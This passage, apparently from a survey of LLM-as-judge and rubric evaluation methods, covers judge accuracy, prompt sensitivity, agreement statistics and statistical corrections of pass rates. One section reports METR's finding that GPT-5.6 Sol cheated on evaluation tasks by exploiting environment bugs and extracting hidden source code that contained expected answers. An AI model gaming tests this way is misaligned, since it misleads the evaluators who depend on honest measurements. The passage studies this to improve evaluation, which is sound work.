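Whether it is fair to correct scores for length depends on why longer answers score higher. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prompted two models to write concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Scores rose by an average of 0.058 for each additional 1,000 characters. Asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so the increase doesn't show that the judge rewarded padding.

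*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) provides some evidence that judges reward content rather than length. For each of six LLM judges, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.60. But a model that wrote about 230 characters per answer and one that wrote about 520 had almost equal average scores, at 0.875 and 0.868. The researchers attribute the correlation to coverage, since answers that cover more of the rubric score higher and are usually longer. All these answers were far shorter than those on HealthBench, so the result may not hold there.

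If the explanation is right, the length adjustment deducts points for content that the rubric asked for. That can still be reasonable, because a busy clinician has to read the answer. But the adjustment then adds a criterion for concision that the rubric lacks, and physicians should have a say in whether 2,000 characters is the right length.

Developers already design for such preferences. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical system built for HealthBench Professional, whose final writing step has a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and a limit of 4,000. The length correction also discourages the longer answers that models tend to write after training on a rubric.

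### When one rule decides the result

Length adjustment changed scores by several points, but in June 2026 a rule about cheating changed one of METR's results by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026) was measuring the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half of the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can keep running.

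METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways from the same attempts.

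| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about the time horizon, which is why the interval is so wide.

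The choice also determines how the model compares with its rivals. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was probably not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks.

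## Whether a scorer applies the rubric as written

The rules for combining verdicts don't include any check that the verdicts are correct. In the chest-pain example, a judge that misses only the careless drug dose (item D) raises Response 1's score from 0.28 to 0.72, and the error can't be seen from the new score alone. Evaluators therefore need to know how often LLM judges get individual items wrong, and why.

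### From an item to a verdict

An LLM judge is a language model surrounded by ordinary software. UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains how Inspect's built-in judges work, and the rubric's meaning can get lost at each step:

1. *Filling in the template.* Inspect inserts the question, the answer under test, the criterion and the grading instructions into a prompt. If the template has a space for the criterion but the dataset doesn't supply one, the space stays empty and the judge grades without a rubric.
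2. *Choosing the evidence.* By default, the judge sees the original question and the final answer, but not the turns between them. If the chatbot asked how long the pain had lasted in an earlier turn, the judge can't tell.
3. *Grouping the items.* An evaluator can write a prompt that asks about one item or about many. A judge with many items has to search the same text for several things at once, and may attach a verdict to the wrong item.
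4. *Reading the verdict.* The judge reasons in writing and ends with a grade of C (correct) or I (incorrect), and a text pattern picks out the last grade. For a fault such as item D, "correct" could mean that the reply contains the fault or that it avoids it, so the instructions have to settle which.
5. *Combining votes.* An evaluator can ask several judge models, in which case Inspect accepts a grade only if more than half of them return it.

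By default, judges usually run with some randomness, so a borderline verdict can change from one run to the next. If nobody specifies a judge, Inspect uses the model under test to grade its own answers.

### How often judges get single items right

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured the accuracy of single verdicts. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 pairs, each with an AI system's output and one rubric item. The judge decides whether the output meets the item. In 1,615 pairs the output is a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other 843 it is a transcript of a coding agent's work, averaging 49,400 tokens.

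Hired annotators and an internal group each labelled every pair without seeing the other group's labels. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of pairs, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The annotation took about 500 hours.

The benchmark's measure is *balanced accuracy*:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met items that the judge marks "met" + share of unmet items that it marks "not met")

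Plain accuracy would be misleading here because the coding agents met 698 of their 843 items. A judge that always answered "met" would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. Peng and colleagues calculate balanced accuracy separately for four types of item in each domain, then average the four. The table shows some of the 18 judges they tested.

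| Scorer | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |

The two human groups average 94.49 on research reports and 90.50 on coding transcripts, so the best judge in each domain is about as accurate as people. The comparison slightly favours the people because the final labels come from them. If both groups made the same mistake, it was labelled correct, and a judge that got the item right lost credit. The two groups also differ by more than eight points on coding, where GPT-5.4 was more accurate than one group and clearly less accurate than the other.

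Even a judge that is right 94.7% of the time on each item will make mistakes on many replies when a rubric has several items. With four items and independent errors, it scores all four correctly for only 80% of replies. If it is right 89.4% of the time on each item, that falls to 64%.

Accuracy also depends on what an item covers. On research reports, judges were most accurate on format and less accurate on reasoning and factual content. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format but 86.4 on logic. On coding transcripts, the hardest items concerned how the agent used tools and whether it followed project rules, which a judge can check only by following the whole transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on planning items and 72.1 on tool use. If a rubric is mostly about one kind of behaviour, the evaluator should therefore check the judge's accuracy on that kind.

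Peng and colleagues read the judges' explanations of their wrong verdicts and found two main causes. In *partial satisfaction*, the judge accepts only part of what the item requires. One item required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of diversification. The judge passed a row that had the study's market, period and conclusion instead. In *requirement expansion*, the judge adds a requirement that isn't in the item. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a software filter because the answer didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard. A judge can also replace the item's rule with a different one. When an item required an agent to write to the user in Chinese, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output because the user had written in English.

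These mistakes depend more on the judge than on the item. The sets of errors made by three of the leading judges overlapped on average by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding agents and often treated optional steps as compulsory, but was more lenient with research reports. Two judges with similar overall accuracy can therefore favour different systems.

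Scorers may apply ordinary rubrics less accurately than these figures suggest. The items came from benchmarks with human-checked rubrics, and Peng and colleagues still removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or unverifiable. One such item required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date or source. They also dropped items that were subjective or combined several conditions, which are common faults in the rubrics Qi and colleagues examined. But newer judges may be more accurate than the models Peng and colleagues tested, which were available in April and May 2026.

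### Batches and repeated votes

Asking about one item per call takes a lot of compute because the judge has to reread the whole output each time. Peng and colleagues tested putting several items in each call, using six judges on a fifth of the benchmark. On research reports, putting two to four items in a call changed scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. Losses were much larger on coding transcripts, where every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two items per call and 35.4 with five.

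A loss of 35 points would leave GLM-5.1 near or below random guessing, and divided attention seems unlikely to cause a drop that large. Peng and colleagues substituted random verdicts for replies their software couldn't read, so formatting failures may account for some of the loss. The sample was also small. A fifth of the coding items probably includes only about 30 unmet ones, spread over four types, so one changed verdict on an unmet item can move the overall score by nearly two points. The direction of the effect is still clear for long transcripts. For a chest-pain reply of a few hundred words, far shorter than even the research reports, asking about all four items at once may do little harm.

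Repeated voting deals with a different problem, the randomness of a single run. If a judge gives the right verdict with probability p, and its votes are independent, the chance that a majority of three is right is:

3p² − 2p³

This is 0.90 for p = 0.8, so voting helps, but it is 0.10 for p = 0.2, so voting makes the wrong verdict more likely. A judge that usually overlooks item D will overlook it more often with three votes than with one.

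Both effects appear in RuVerBench. Most judges gained from voting, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, gained 4.3 points on coding with five. But GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes and lost 3.6 with nine. On about a fifth of the coding items, it was wrong in most of its nine runs. A single vote was right on 10.5% of those items, a majority of three on 6.5% and a majority of seven on 2.4%. (A majority of nine was right on none, but that follows from how the researchers chose the group.)

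### Can the rubric's wording predict the verdict?

RuVerBench suggests that good judges mostly apply the rubric items, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that judges respond to the rubric's wording without properly using the answer. In that study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, judged four other models' answers to HealthBench. Classifiers trained to predict its verdicts from the text of the rubric item alone reached a balanced accuracy between 0.80 and 0.88. Words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in items that the judge marked as unmet.

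Some of this predictability would exist even with a perfect judge, because items differ in how often answers meet them. Most chatbots tell a user with chest pain to seek help, while few give a specific dose of clotting factor. Anyone who knew that could predict many verdicts without reading an answer. HealthBench's penalties may also explain the link with "fail". An item such as "fails to direct the user to emergency help" describes a fault that most answers probably don't have, so "not met" is the right verdict for those answers.

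Bagaria and colleagues recognised that differences in difficulty could explain the classifiers' success, so they ran two further experiments. In the first, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote two answers to the same question, one intended to meet a rubric item and one intended to violate it. A good judge should mark the item as met in the first answer and not met in the second, but the judge did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

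The full results fit a simpler explanation than that the judge pays little attention to the answer. About 60% of the judge's individual verdicts were right. The last column of the table shows what would happen if it had a 60% chance of being right on each answer, regardless of the item's wording.

| Verdicts on the two answers | Observed | Expected at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 186 (37.7%) | 36% |
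| Both wrong | 88 (17.8%) | 16% |
| Same verdict on both | 219 (44.4%) | 48% |

A judge that relied only on the item's wording would give both answers the same verdict every time. Qwen2.5-7B did so slightly less often than a merely inaccurate judge would. The experiment is good evidence that the model judged these answers poorly, but weak evidence that the wording decided its verdicts. The researchers checked the answer pairs by hand, but they accept that errors in constructing them may have contributed to the result.

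In the second experiment, Mistral-7B reversed the meaning of the rubric item while the answer stayed the same. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. In most of the remaining cases, the judge marked both the item and its opposite as unmet. This could be a bias towards "not met", but both verdicts could also be correct. For example, an answer that doesn't mention emergency care meets neither "advises emergency care" nor "advises against emergency care".

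A bias towards "not met" would matter a great deal if it is real, because it would take points away from good replies on items A to C but hide the fault in item D. However, results from a 7B model are weak evidence about the judges that most evaluators would choose today. In RuVerBench, the similarly small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was barely better than chance on research reports, while the best judge scored 94.7. No judge could get close to that score without reading the reports, unless the items were almost perfectly predictable. To find out whether strong judges have a smaller version of the same bias, someone would have to repeat the reversal experiments with them, preferably with answers written by experts.

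### When the wording changes and the meaning doesn't

A more direct test is to reword the judge's instructions and see whether the verdict changes. Some verdicts would change anyway, because a judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) therefore collects each verdict four times, twice with each of two wordings. The effect of rewording is the judge's rate of agreement with itself on the same wording minus its rate across wordings. If a judge repeats 97% of its verdicts when the wording stays the same and 92% when it changes, the effect is five percentage points.

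Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks tested, and on two of them the loss was large enough to matter by a preset threshold. The loss was largest when judges gave ratings from 1 to 5, at about three times the next largest, which is another reason to prefer yes/no items. The numbers on a rating scale also seem to influence judges independently of the descriptions attached to them. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the numbering of rating scales but kept each level's definition. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the new ratings, converted back to the original numbering, agreed with the original ratings no better than those from a plain repeat did, and usually less well.

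How much wording matters depends on the judge. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much larger effects with mostly older models such as GPT-4o. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 for repeated verdicts with the same prompt, but averaged about 0.4 across five wordings. Some of the wordings differed slightly in meaning. One used the word "understandable" and another the phrase "clear and easy to comprehend", and a response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. However, people who worked from the same set of wordings were more consistent than the models, so these differences in meaning can't fully explain the models' inconsistency.

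The fixed part of the prompt also affects the verdicts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges apply the same HealthBench items with two prompts. The judges matched physicians' verdicts less well with HealthBench's official grading prompt than with a plainer one, even though the official prompt requires an explanation before the verdict. The difference was 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met".

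Telling the judge to be strict isn't a reliable remedy. Peng and colleagues added an instruction to pass an item only if the output met it explicitly and completely. On coding transcripts, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six judges in this test.

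A judge's sensitivity to rubric wording and answer order can at least serve as a warning that its verdict may be wrong. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) had five open models choose the better of two answers under three rubrics. The standard rubric asked for the better answer, the strict one required rejecting any answer with a material error, and the third required checking the evidence first. Each judge also saw the answers in both orders. The researchers gave each majority verdict a risk score based on how much the judgments shifted and on two measures of the judges' uncertainty, without human labels. On LLMBar, a test of instruction-following, the majority was wrong in 37% of all cases but in 24% of the half with the lowest risk scores.

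This method can catch errors that a vote conceals. In one example from another benchmark, the panel was unanimous and wrong, but its preference shifted unusually far when the two answers swapped places. But Ba and colleagues don't report the effect of wording separately from the effect of order. Their strict rubric changes the rule as well as the wording, so a judge may be right to change its verdict. Even in the low-risk half, almost a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, so a stable verdict on anything important still needs checking.

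### Wording a penalty

Items that contain a negation, such as item D, "gives a drug dose without asking about allergies", are hard for judges. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote each of 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations in four versions, as a plain requirement, a negated one, a conditional one and one with an exception. The plain and negated versions had the same meaning, as did the conditional version and the one with an exception. If a judge's verdict on a conversation differs between two versions with the same meaning, one of the verdicts must be wrong.

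Six low-cost judges did this in 11% to 12% of cases with English items and 14% to 15% with Korean items. The odds that two judges disagreed were 5.6 times as high for the three complex forms as for plain requirements. In one case, the Korean item required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarised the conversation but returned "violated", an error that a reader could not detect from its description of the evidence alone.

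Claude Opus 5.5 was much steadier, giving contradictory verdicts in at most 3.5% of the constructed test cases in either language. It isn't clear how much of this is due to the model's ability, because Claude also wrote the test materials and nobody reviewed them before the experiment. The verdicts could also be consistent but wrong, and there were no human labels to check them against.

These results fit Li and colleagues' decision to remove penalties from RubricHub, but rewording item D as a positive item would reward blank replies. It would be better to ask the judge separately whether the reply gives a drug dose and whether it asks about allergies. Code can then subtract 8 points if the first answer is yes and the second is no. This handles Response 1 correctly only if both answers are right. If the judge answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent,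 both will be right about 90% of the time, so splitting the item helps only if the judge gets the original wording wrong more than about 10% of the time.

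## What scorers are checked against and how their errors are corrected

To identify a scorer's errors, an evaluator needs correct verdicts to compare against the scorer's. For open-ended outputs, these reference labels usually come from people, and evaluators disagree about how much authority the labels have. Some treat them as the truth. Others treat people as scorers who also make mistakes. Still others hold that some items have no single right verdict, so people who disagree may all be correct. An evaluator's view on this affects which judge they should choose and how they should adjust its scores.

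### Physicians as the standard

For HealthBench, OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's verdicts against physicians' on the consensus items, using *macro F1*. The F1 for "met" is high only if most of the judge's "met" verdicts match the physicians' and the judge also finds most of the items that physicians marked "met". Macro F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. OpenAI's published score for GPT-4.1 is 0.709, although *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as 0.79.

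Either figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with one another. On HealthBench, they gave conflicting verdicts in more than a fifth of cases. In *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), two physicians applied 292 items to answers about 50 cases from online medical forums. Their macro F1 against each other was 0.89, while GPT-4.1 reached 0.76.

The theoretical upper bound for a judge may be higher than the 0.89 given by Yan and colleagues, because a judge could agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other if physicians make mistakes. Suppose two physicians each give the wrong verdict on 10% of yes/no items, independently. They would agree with each other on 82% of the items, but a perfect scorer would agree with each of them on 90%.

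### Items with more than one right verdict

If disagreement is due to mistakes, evaluators can collect several verdicts on each output and take the majority. But some disagreement persists: *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and still disagreed after the researchers collected more ratings and varied the context.

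Language models also disagree on such cases. Han and Kim's study of emotional-support conversations included 36 cases where the client only hinted that an exception to the rule applied. Depending on the model, between 43% and 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. A counsellor could defend either reading, so a single reference label would wrongly make some of these judges look inaccurate.

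*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls an item *indeterminate* when more than one verdict on it is reasonable. It argues that making people choose one option hides this. Suppose ten people apply "uses plain language" to two replies, and each reply gets seven verdicts of "met" and three of "not met". On the first reply, everyone thinks only their own verdict is defensible. On the second, all ten think either verdict is reasonable but have to pick one. A judge that returns "not met" contradicts seven people on the first reply and nobody on the second, but the usual check counts it as wrong on both.

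*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* proposes asking people for every option they consider reasonable. A simpler version adds "maybe" to a yes/no item and tells people to use it whenever both answers seem defensible. The published version of the paper reports tests of nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings. This was the largest gap found, so the usual method may do little harm on many tasks.

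All three views can be right about different items. If a physician overlooks a sentence telling the user to call an ambulance, a second physician will probably catch the mistake, but adding more physicians won't settle what counts as plain language.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two scorers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never agree about what is bad. Suppose a person and a judge each pass 90% of 1,000 outputs and agree on 85% of them:

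| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 825 | 75 |
| Person fails | 75 | 25 |

If the judge had passed 90% of outputs at random, the two would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the scorers achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or 0.17. The low value correctly signals a problem, because the judge caught only 25 of the 100 outputs that the person failed.

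Other statistics define chance agreement differently. Gwet's AC1 assumes much less of it when one verdict dominates, and gives 0.82 for the table above. Yan and colleagues used AC1 to measure whether their physicians agreed about the quality of rubric items. The physicians approved 96% and 91% of the items, with an AC1 of 0.89, but the published figures imply a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.2. If the evaluator prints the four counts, readers can avoid being misled by either statistic.

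*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 LLM judges from nine providers, in a study of about 541,000 judgments. One test used MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers, for which experts had recorded their preferences. The judges matched the experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement.

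Chance agreement can't fully explain the gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If each answer in a pair wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and a judge that agrees with experts on 85% of pairs has a kappa of 0.70. MT-Bench also lets experts declare ties, which the raw figures exclude and the kappas apparently include, so part of the gap may come from judges that handle ties badly. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was only about 10 points.

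The judges' ranking also depended on the choice of reference labels. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. The MT-Bench kappas are so close together that small differences move a judge several places, but on JudgeBench the kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88. An evaluator who needs a judge for factual correctness learns little from how well it predicts preferences.

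### Judges that agree with themselves and with one another

Repeating a judgment is cheaper than hiring experts, so evaluators sometimes report how often a judge gives the same verdict twice. But a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability above 0.95 but were strongly biased toward answers in one position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one of them roughly 69% of the time. The researchers ran every judge at the setting that removes most randomness, which makes high repeatability even less informative.

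Ratings can also be consistent without matching human judgment. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave 97% of answers the same score all three times, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the average of nine people's scores and were 23 points too high on average. Both models are weak judges by current standards, but newer models are also more consistent with themselves than with one another. Han and Kim report kappas of 0.74 to 0.97 for repeated verdicts, compared with averages between models from different companies of 0.71 on English items and 0.55 on Korean ones.

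*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement among models from different companies can substitute for human labels. Five LLM judges and three people scored each of 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two LLM judges, between two people, and between an LLM judge and a person.

| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
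|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

In the first two rows, the last column is about 40% lower than the other two. It would be close to them if judges and people applied the same standard and differed only through random error, so the judges share a standard that people don't. Adding more judges to a panel would cancel their individual errors but strengthen the error they share. The gap between the columns is much smaller where the requirements can be checked.

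Mukherjee and colleagues also found that judges can easily look better than people by accident. On task quality, a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.418 with one person's scores and 0.519 with the average of all three people's scores. The second correlation is higher than the correlation between two people, but only because an average contains less random error than a single person's scores.

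*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found an even wider gap when three LLM judges and three human annotators rated how comprehensive some legal analyses were. The judges' agreement with one another was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, compared with 0.09 for the annotators. Each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the annotators' average (0.16 to 0.33). This is weaker evidence, though, because the annotators agreed so little that their average is a poor standard, and even an excellent judge might have done badly against it.

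### The same verdict for different reasons

A scorer may reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. DeLucia and colleagues used three models to judge whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out anything important, and compared the models' explanations with clinicians' notes. In one case, the clinician and the model both judged an answer about weightlifting during pregnancy incomplete. The clinician noted that it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, whereas the model cited the lack of a list of symptoms and conditions that should make the user stop.

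When the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same omission in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapped in 45.2% and named entirely different omissions in 30.2%. A developer who used the judge's explanation to improve the chatbot could therefore get a longer answer that still lacked the information the clinician found missing. But an answer can have many gaps, and two clinicians might also name different ones, so it is hard to know how bad 24.6% is without measuring how often clinicians agree with each other. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges in the study, also decided whether the reasons matched.

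The study also has a problem with its reference labels. In one of its two datasets, clinicians recorded the omissions themselves. In the other, taken from HealthBench, the "clinician" label came from GPT-4.1, which applied the physicians' checklist items to model answers. Judges given the same items scored a complete answer above an incomplete one 85% to 93% of the time. DeLucia and colleagues excluded this result as circular, because one model was checking another's application of the same checklist. With the other rubrics, the judges ranked the pair correctly 49% to 66% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

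### Correcting a pass rate

Evaluators use imperfect judges because they are cheap. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that checking one explanation costs 1.7 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 60 cents with three people. The model disagreed with the human majority 42 times, and in 33 of those cases it rejected an explanation that the majority had accepted. Errors that fall mostly in one direction shift a system's score, but an evaluator who knows how often they happen can estimate the shift and remove it.

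Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It needs two figures:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes.
- *Specificity* is the share of truly bad outputs that the judge fails.

The judge's passes are a mixture of good outputs that it recognised and bad outputs that it let through:

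observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and two chatbots have true pass rates of 0.60 and 0.70. Their measured pass rates would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The first is too high and the second slightly too low, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. The correction formula subtracts the false positive rate (0.2) from each measured rate and divides the result by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0.7). This recovers both true rates, since (0.62 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7 = 0.60 and (0.69 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7 = 0.70.

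The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both chatbots. Suppose the second chatbot writes more persuasively, and the judge's specificity on its replies falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The judge will then pass 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.72, of that chatbot's replies. An evaluator who still uses a specificity of 0.8 will calculate a corrected pass rate of 0.74, although the true rate is 0.7.

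| | True rate | Judge's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Second chatbot, same error rates | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Second chatbot, specificity of 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

In the last case, the uncorrected scores happen to show the right gap of 10 points, and the correction changes it to 14. The extra passes added 3 points to the judge's score, and dividing by 0.7 increased that to more than 4. With a worse judge, the divisor is smaller, so the correction increases the error more.

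*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a real judge's error rates can differ widely between the models it scores. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The divisor in the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. With Gemma 4 31B as judge on the biology questions, it was 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma 3's. In one comparison, using one set of error rates for both models reversed the result, and the confidence interval clearly favoured the wrong model.

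Fiedler recommends estimating the divisor separately for each system and sharing the error rates only if the difference is small compared with its uncertainty. This removes some of the saving, because the evaluator needs human labels for every system at least once. Zheng and colleagues took a related precaution when they trained a judge for ClinConsensus on physicians' verdicts. They used answers from 12 models for training and tested the judge on 82,500 verdicts about 11 others.

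### The cost of a small labelled sample

A judge's error rates are estimated from a limited number of human labels. If a judge correctly rejects 32 of 40 bad outputs, its estimated specificity is 0.8, but a different 40 might have given 0.7 or 0.9. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared LLM judges with a legal expert on 30 documents and found, based on confidence intervals, that the agreement scores were unreliable.

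Lee and colleagues combine this uncertainty with the uncertainty from the test outputs:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m₀* + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m₁*] ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)²

Here *p* is the judge's pass rate on *n* outputs, *t* is the corrected pass rate, *a* is sensitivity and *b* is specificity. The labelled sample contains *m₁* good outputs and *m₀* bad ones. The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

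For the first chatbot, suppose the judge scores 1,000 replies and people label another 100 chosen at random, of which 60 are good and 40 bad. The corrected score is 0.60, give or take 0.11. Having the judge score a million replies would only reduce the margin to 0.10, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. A comparison between two chatbots is more precise if the judge has the same error rates on both, since errors in estimating those rates then largely cancel.

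The evaluator could also ignore the judge and average the 100 labels, which would give 0.60 with a margin of 0.10, so the judge has added nothing to the estimate. Lee and colleagues work out when their correction does better than this average. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 0.85, even when the true pass rate is 0.5 and the judge can score unlimited outputs. They have to be higher still for pass rates closer to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges they tested on user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, met this requirement. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

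### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same labels. Instead of estimating the judge's error rates, the evaluator starts with the average human label and adjusts it for how typical the labelled sample seems to be:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + (judge's pass rate on the other outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose people pass 64% of the 100 labelled replies and the judge passes 65% of them, but the judge passes 62% of the other 1,000. The labelled replies were probably a little better than usual, so the estimated pass rate is 64% + (62% − 65%), or 61%. If the judge is consistently too generous, the bias raises both of its pass rates and cancels out.

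A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the bracket by a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, that number is close to 0, so the result is close to the average human label. The table shows approximate margins of error for the first chatbot, calculated with the same judge, 100 random labels and 1,000 other replies.

| Method | Centred on | Margin of error |
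|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 0.62 | ±0.03 |
| Average of the human labels | 0.60 | ±0.10 |
| Correction for error rates | 0.60 | ±0.11 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.60 | ±0.08 |
| PPI++ | 0.60 | ±0.07 |

The uncorrected score has the smallest margin of error but is biased, and scoring more replies would narrow the margin without removing the bias. PPI++ is the best of the other methods here. In Fiedler's simulations, it also performed well when the judge's errors differed between systems, because it uses separate labels for each system.

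Prediction-powered inference works only if the labelled outputs resemble the rest. But evaluators often collect extra bad outputs to study a judge's mistakes, and some reuse labels from an older system. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased in these cases, while their correction still works if the judge's error rates haven't changed. An evaluator with fresh labels on a random sample of every system's outputs should prefer prediction-powered inference. Someone with an old or deliberately unbalanced set can use the correction, but only after checking that the judge's error rates are the same across systems.

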